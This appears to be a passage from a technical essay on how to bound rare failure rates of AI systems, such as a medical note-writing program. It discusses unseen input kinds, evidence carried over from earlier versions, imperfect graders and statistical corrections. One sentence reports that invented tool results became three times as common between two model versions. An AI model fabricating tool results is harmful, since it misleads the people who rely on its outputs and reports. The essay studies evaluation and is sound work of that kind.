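Even a random sample will miss some kinds of input. The Good-Turing method, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, can also estimate what share of future inputs will be of kinds missing from the sample. Its estimate is the share of sampled inputs whose kind appeared exactly once.

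Suppose ten consultations include four coughs, three bad backs, one rash, one travel vaccination and one joint visit by a mother and baby. Three of the ten are the only ones of their kind, so an estimated 30% of future consultations will be of a kind not yet seen. If we remove each consultation in turn, the other nine include none like it in three cases out of ten, so a new consultation should be unfamiliar about that often.

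In a more realistic sample of 3,000 consultations, 24 might each be the only one of its kind, so an estimated 0.8% of future consultations would be of kinds missing from the sample. If the program made a severe error in one in 100 notes on those kinds, these errors would add 8 in 100,000 to the failure probability, four times the surgeries' limit. The 3,000 clean notes would provide no direct evidence about this part of the risk.

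The estimate rises as people sort the inputs more finely, from almost nothing new when "child" is one kind to almost everything new when every combination of age, illness and drug is its own kind. A sensible rule is to separate inputs that the program might handle differently, but that takes judgement. The estimate also has random error. To get an upper bound, the team can fix its list of kinds and then draw a second sample. If none of 3,000 new consultations falls outside the list, then fewer than 0.1% of consultations are of unlisted kinds, with 95% confidence. The estimate and the bound apply only to the population the team sampled, so the team can't use them to foresee a new group of patients.

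### Evidence from an earlier version

Updates cause a different mismatch, because the component that people use is no longer the one the team tested. The strict response is to repeat all the testing, which few companies could afford with every release.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how to build confidence in a system's safety while it is in limited use. The operator starts small and expands as safe operation accumulates, much as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for a new type of aircraft. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop et al. consider this unavoidable, because any claim of extreme safety made before release has a real chance of being wrong.

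Suppose an assessor has 90% confidence that a component will never make a particular error, and the component then completes 10,000 demands without making it. In the worst case, the chance of no such error is still 97% over the next 10,000 demands and 93% over the next 100,000. With a uniform prior instead, the figures would be 50% and 9%.

The argument needs a justified prior, which is hard to get for a neural network. It also works only if early use resembles later use and somebody notices the errors. If the first surgeries to install the program have mostly simple cases, a clean record there is weak evidence of how it will perform at the others.

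Using evidence from before an update to assess the new version also requires assuming that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues found that, for cars, every safe mile driven by the old version counts for the new one if the assessor is certain of this assumption. With 80% confidence, the new version still needed to drive 69 million miles itself, even though the old version had already driven 69 million. Salako and Muhammad mention later work that uses evidence from before a change, but it also relies on assumptions about improvement or on prior confidence that the software has no faults.

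For language models, the premise is often false. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose in 13 of Williams and colleagues' 20 categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Some of the increases were tiny, but invented tool results became three times as common.

For some hazards, a company can reuse the old inputs instead of the old results. If doctors have already established the correct drug list for 150,000 consultations, the new version can write a note for each, and a program can compare the drugs in each note with the correct list. If 500 notes differ, the doctors need to read only those, which costs £5,000 instead of £1.5 million. This tests the new version directly for false drug entries, provided the vendor hasn't tuned it on those consultations and the mix of patients hasn't changed.

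### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

A team can measure how much a mismatch matters in a given deployment by recording the expected rates before release and measuring the actual rates afterwards with the same grader. If the rates differ, two comparisons help locate the cause. Williams and colleagues first replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the result with its real behaviour. The inputs were the same, so any difference came from the test setup. They then compared replays of GPT-5.4 on old and new conversations, where any difference came from the inputs.

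Most of the largest errors came from the setup, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For ordinary chat over a few months, outdated inputs seem to cause much smaller errors than the factor of 100 in the joint-visit example. The result covers misbehaviour that occurs at least a few times per 100,000 replies, and it may not hold for rarer errors or for a hospital that starts using the product in a new way. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week within a single release, often by more than they changed between releases, so one comparison soon after launch isn't enough.

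The surgeries couldn't check a rate of one in 50,000 this way without reading as many notes as the original test required, but they could check more common errors of the same kind. If they expected 1% of notes to contain a false drug entry, including harmless ones, then 3,000 live notes should contain about 30. Finding 60 would mean something differed from the test. A count near 30 would be reassuring, though the rare severe entries could still come from a kind of visit that hardly affects the total.

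The mix of visits is easier to check, because the appointment system could count joint visits without a doctor grading any notes. If joint visits made up 0.01% of the test consultations and live use matched the test, 3,000 live consultations would probably include no joint visits. At the buyers' rate of 1%, they would include about 30.

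## Can the graders recognise rare errors?

Even if the test inputs match real use exactly, a test counts only the failures that its grader recognises. Confident errors are among the hardest to recognise because they look like correct answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers can still certify a failure rate with an imperfect grader if they measure its mistakes and allow for them. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) instead concludes that a model grader's scores can indicate whether a change made answers safer, but not how often answers are unsafe. For rare severe errors, the arithmetic and most of the evidence support Afrasyab's view.

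### A million outputs with ten severe errors

Suppose a program writes a million notes, and ten contain a severe error. An automatic grader catches 80% of severe errors and wrongly flags 0.1% of good notes. It will flag about eight of the bad notes and 1,000 of the good ones, so more than 99% of its flags are false alarms. Kucharski gives a similar example in *Small hallucinations, big problems*. If a model looks for an event with a one-in-1,000 chance of having happened, and it is wrong 1% of the time, ten out of eleven of its alerts are false.

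Doctors can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged notes. Having two doctors read each flagged note, at £5 per doctor, costs about £10,000, compared with £10 million for reading all the notes. But the doctors won't see the two errors that the grader missed.

If the testers know that the grader catches 80% of severe errors, they can allow for the ones it misses. Eight confirmed errors in the million notes give a 95% upper bound of 14.4 per million on the rate of errors that the grader can catch. Dividing by 0.8 gives 18 per million for all severe errors, just within the surgeries' limit of 20 per million (one in 50,000). If the grader actually catches only half, which the testers can't tell from the million notes, the same eight errors give a bound of 29 per million, and the program fails.

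### How missed errors loosen the bound

If a program fails with probability p and the grader has sensitivity s, a test produces a recognised failure with probability ps. When n tests produce no confirmed failures, the rule of three limits ps to 3/n, and therefore

p ≤ 3/(ns)

The surgeries need 150,000 clean notes if the grader is perfect, 187,500 if it catches 80% of severe errors, and 750,000 if it catches 20%.

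Testers usually estimate s by planting errors and counting how many the grader catches. If it catches all 30 planted errors, the lowest sensitivity consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 90%, the solution of s³⁰ = 0.05. The final bound must also allow for chance variation in both estimates. One way is to use 97.5% confidence for each, which raises the number of clean notes needed to about 209,000.

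The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as natural ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found this difficult when they created omissions by deleting facts from medical notes. Notes often repeat important facts, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of one failed, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. A test set made only from the successful deletions would underrepresent facts that a note mentions twice. Alarm thresholds set on planted errors also didn't carry over to notes from commercial products. If a grader catches every planted error but only half of the natural ones, the true bound is twice the one the testers report.

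Another way to estimate graders' sensitivity is to have two people look for natural errors independently and compare what they find. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people read 80 conversations with a food-ordering assistant. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. The first reader therefore caught eight of the nine conversations the second had flagged, and the second caught eight of the first's 15. If their misses were unrelated, there would be about 17 defective conversations in total (15 × 9/8), of which they found 16 between them. But a plausible error will probably fool both readers, so this method overestimates sensitivity to confident errors.

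### How well models grade

Afrasyab tested whether telling medical models to consider what information was missing made them less likely to give a firm answer without enough evidence. GPT-5.4 nano graded the answers, and physicians reviewed samples without knowing its grades. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4 nano flagged all six that most of the physicians called unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%.

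With a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, the measured benefit of the instruction fell from 24.7 percentage points to 13.1. Of 3,534 answers, 1,147 were graded unsafe only by GPT-5.4 nano and 15 only by Sonnet. Two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge. However, of the answers in the enriched sample that the physicians considered unsafe, Sonnet had graded only one, so its sensitivity is unknown. A grader that raises fewer false alarms can look better than another even if it misses more errors.

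*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes a model used to check whether generated text gave a patient a particular diagnosis. Measured against a human reader's judgements of 300 texts, the model missed none of the 32 positive cases but raised 19 false alarms. The table applies these rates, and those of Fox and colleagues' two best methods for finding omissions, to the million notes with ten severe errors.

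| Grader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Severe errors caught | False alarms | Cost of reading the flagged notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | £10,000 |
| Fox and colleagues, separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 2 or 3 | 27,000 | £270,000 |
| Fox and colleagues, one long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 4 | 62,000 | £620,000 |
| Diagnosis judge in the privacy study | 100% (32 of 32) | 7.1% | Up to 10 | 71,000 | £710,000 |
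| GPT-5.4 nano in Afrasyab | 100% (6 of 6) | 45% | Up to 10 | 450,000 | £4.5 million |

The tasks differ, and none of the rates is for severe errors in real notes. Still, the lowest measured false-alarm rate in the table is 27 times the invented one, so the first example probably underestimates how much review an open-ended task would need.

Omissions are especially hard for models to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a model grader on pairs of notes that differed by one error. On their measure, where 50% is chance, the versions scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. This seriously weakens safety testing because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. Detection improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but as the table shows, it still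 missed most omissions.

Fluent explanations can also mislead a grader that has the right answer. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, had four models grade up to 142 answers about rare diseases. Experts had marked all of these answers as failures, and the models were given the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o mini passed 47.9% of the answers, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, passed all 138 for which it gave a valid score. The reasoning in one answer mentioned signs of the correct diagnosis, pyloric atresia, but the final answer was duodenal atresia, and the automatic graders gave it full marks. The graders were small or old models, and newer ones may do better.

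Many tests of medical AI give the grader a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into answers and found that the scores often didn't change, even after a hundredfold dose error. Rubrics worked best when they named the specific fact to check, so they are more useful for known hazards than for errors nobody has anticipated.

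Sometimes the grader flags an error but the test doesn't count it. The food-ordering company's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In the privacy study, failed calls to the model led to duplicated records, and reviewers had to change 24 patients' labels from negative to positive. Testers should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole grading process, including the software that records the verdicts.

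### How well people agree

Expert graders also make mistakes. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings because the physician had called 87.8% of one set of answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% of another, and had given almost identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers.

Even careful clinicians often disagree about what counts as a serious error. In Farrow and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed in 69.2% of cases on whether an inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of physicians rated 1,387 cases, and their agreement on errors was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *One note in three* (2026) cites a study of 220 emergency-department notes in which two raters' quality scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

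Clear written definitions probably help graders agree. Two models that graded the importance of missing facts without a rubric had an agreement of 0.18. Two other models that used a rubric reached 0.66, though the difference is partly due to the choice of models and facts. Two clinicians who used Fox and colleagues' rubric matched the existing grades on 25 of 32 findings and never differed from them by more than one grade. A difference of one grade can still move an error into or out of the severe class, so a cautious tester would count an error as severe if either clinician does.

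High percentage agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. In the mental-health study by Liu and colleagues, two model graders agreed 97.6% of the time on whether the advice included tests or specialists. Nearly all their judgments were "no", and their agreement was zero after correcting for chance. Two graders of medical notes could agree on 99.9% of notes without agreeing on a single severe error.

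Graders also need the right reference to check against. According to *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), graders that flag every statement missing from a transcript greatly overestimate hallucination, because they count reasonable medical inferences as inventions. A doctor's own note can be a worse reference than the transcript. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Asgari and colleagues also used one of these collections, PriMock, but their doctors compared the AI's notes with the transcripts.

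### Correcting the count

If testers know a grader's error rates, they can estimate the true failure rate without confirming each flag. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, starts from the share of outputs that the grader flags, q. This consists of real failures that it catches and good outputs that it wrongly flags:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Here f is the false-alarm rate. Solving for the failure probability gives

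p = (q − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe this correction for model graders. It works well for common failures. For example, if a grader with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 5.9% of outputs, the corrected failure rate is 5%.

In the million-note example, the expected number of flags is 1,008, which the correction converts to the true number of severe errors, ten. But the number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The correction divides by s − f, or about 0.8, so the estimated number of errors has a standard deviation of about 40, four times the true number. In about 40% of such tests, the grader would raise fewer than 1,000 flags and the estimate would be negative.

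Uncertainty about f makes the estimate even less reliable. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.11% but the testers think it is 0.10%, they will estimate about 135 severe errors instead of ten. Measuring f to within one in 100,000, the true failure rate, would take about ten million notes that experts had confirmed as good, and with that many expert verdicts the testers wouldn't need the correction.

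*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a real example from a different task, in which a model judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it matched less than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. Three cases in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so a correction like this can't distinguish a severe-error rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

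Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction also fails if a grader flags nothing. Their quality gate caught none of 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, in which case a clean result would be no evidence that defects are absent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(s − f)² as the grader gets worse. In the million-note example, s − f is 0.8, which is too high to signal a problem, so the difficulty would come entirely from the rarity of the errors. Fiedler also found that a grader's error rates can change with the model it grades. On biology questions, s − f for one grader was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A vendor therefore can't assume that a grader's error rates measured on an old version will hold for the new one.

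Feng and colleagues build the uncertainty about s and f into a pass mark for the number of flags. Suppose the surgeries grade a million notes automatically and estimate the 0.1% false-alarm rate from 3,000 good notes. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the program passes the surgeries' limit of one in 50,000 only if the grader flags fewer than about 65 notes. A perfect program would get about 1,000 flags, all of them false, and fail. Failing it is still appropriate, because the data can't show that it meets the limit. Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a permitted failure rate of 25%, where automatic grading can be much more useful.

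### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader in a different way. Experts grade a random sample, the model grades both that sample and a much larger set, and the estimate is

expert failure rate in the sample + model's flag rate in the large set − model's flag rate in the sample

The last two terms adjust for chance variation in the sample. If the sample happens to contain fewer flagged notes than usual, the estimate goes up. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the model is.

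For rare failures, the estimate from a single test can still be useless. Suppose that doctors find no severe errors in 3,000 notes and the model flags 1,008 notes per million in the large set. If the model flagged three of the 3,000 notes, the estimate is eight severe errors per million, close to the true rate of ten. If it flagged two, the estimate is 341 per million, and if it flagged four, the estimate is −325 per million.

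A refined version called PPI++ gives the model less weight when its flags are poorly correlated with the experts' verdicts. If the experts have found no failures, the measured correlation is zero and PPI++ gives the model no weight. The testers then have only the 3,000 clean notes, which give the ordinary bound of 0.1%. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that PPI++ does worse than expert labels alone if the correlation is too weak for the size of the expert sample.

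Even with the ideal weight, the model would hardly help. Its flags have a correlation of about 0.08 with the truth in this example, because nearly all of them are false alarms. Using them reduces the variance of the estimate by 0.6%, the same reduction as having the doctors read 19 more notes. If the error occurred in 5% of notes instead, a grader with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate would cut the variance by about half, the same reduction as having the doctors read another 3,000 notes.

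### Where the truth is cheap to check

These problems nearly disappear when a program can determine the right answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues could therefore measure error rates of a few in 10,000 on arithmetic questions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses tests that run the generated code. Because grading took little effort, the researchers could compare their estimates with direct counts of at least five failures for each target. This comparison revealed that some importance-sampling estimates were far below the count, and others were far above it because a single rare failure dominated the result.

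A simulator likewise records where every car is, so a program can check whether a perception module has missed any. For tasks like these, a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000 or lower can be credible, though it covers only the questions or scenes in the test and the failures the program checks for. Code, for example, can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out.

Diagnosis is much harder to grade, because the correct answer may not be known for months, if ever. To find what a summary of a long medical record leaves out, the grader has to read the whole record. If two doctors together catch 80% of severe errors and find none in 3,000 summaries, the results support an upper bound of about one in 800 on the rate of severe errors. This bound is credible only if someone has measured the 80% detection rate.

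Testers can make much stronger claims about a narrow error that a program can check than about "any severe error". An example of a narrow error is a false drug entry in a consultation whose drug list doctors have already confirmed. To show that the probability of any severe error is below one in 50,000, testers would need to know how many severe errors the doctors miss. Measuring that takes a large collection of naturally occurring severe errors, including ones that careful readers overlooked, and nobody has such a collection for a good component.
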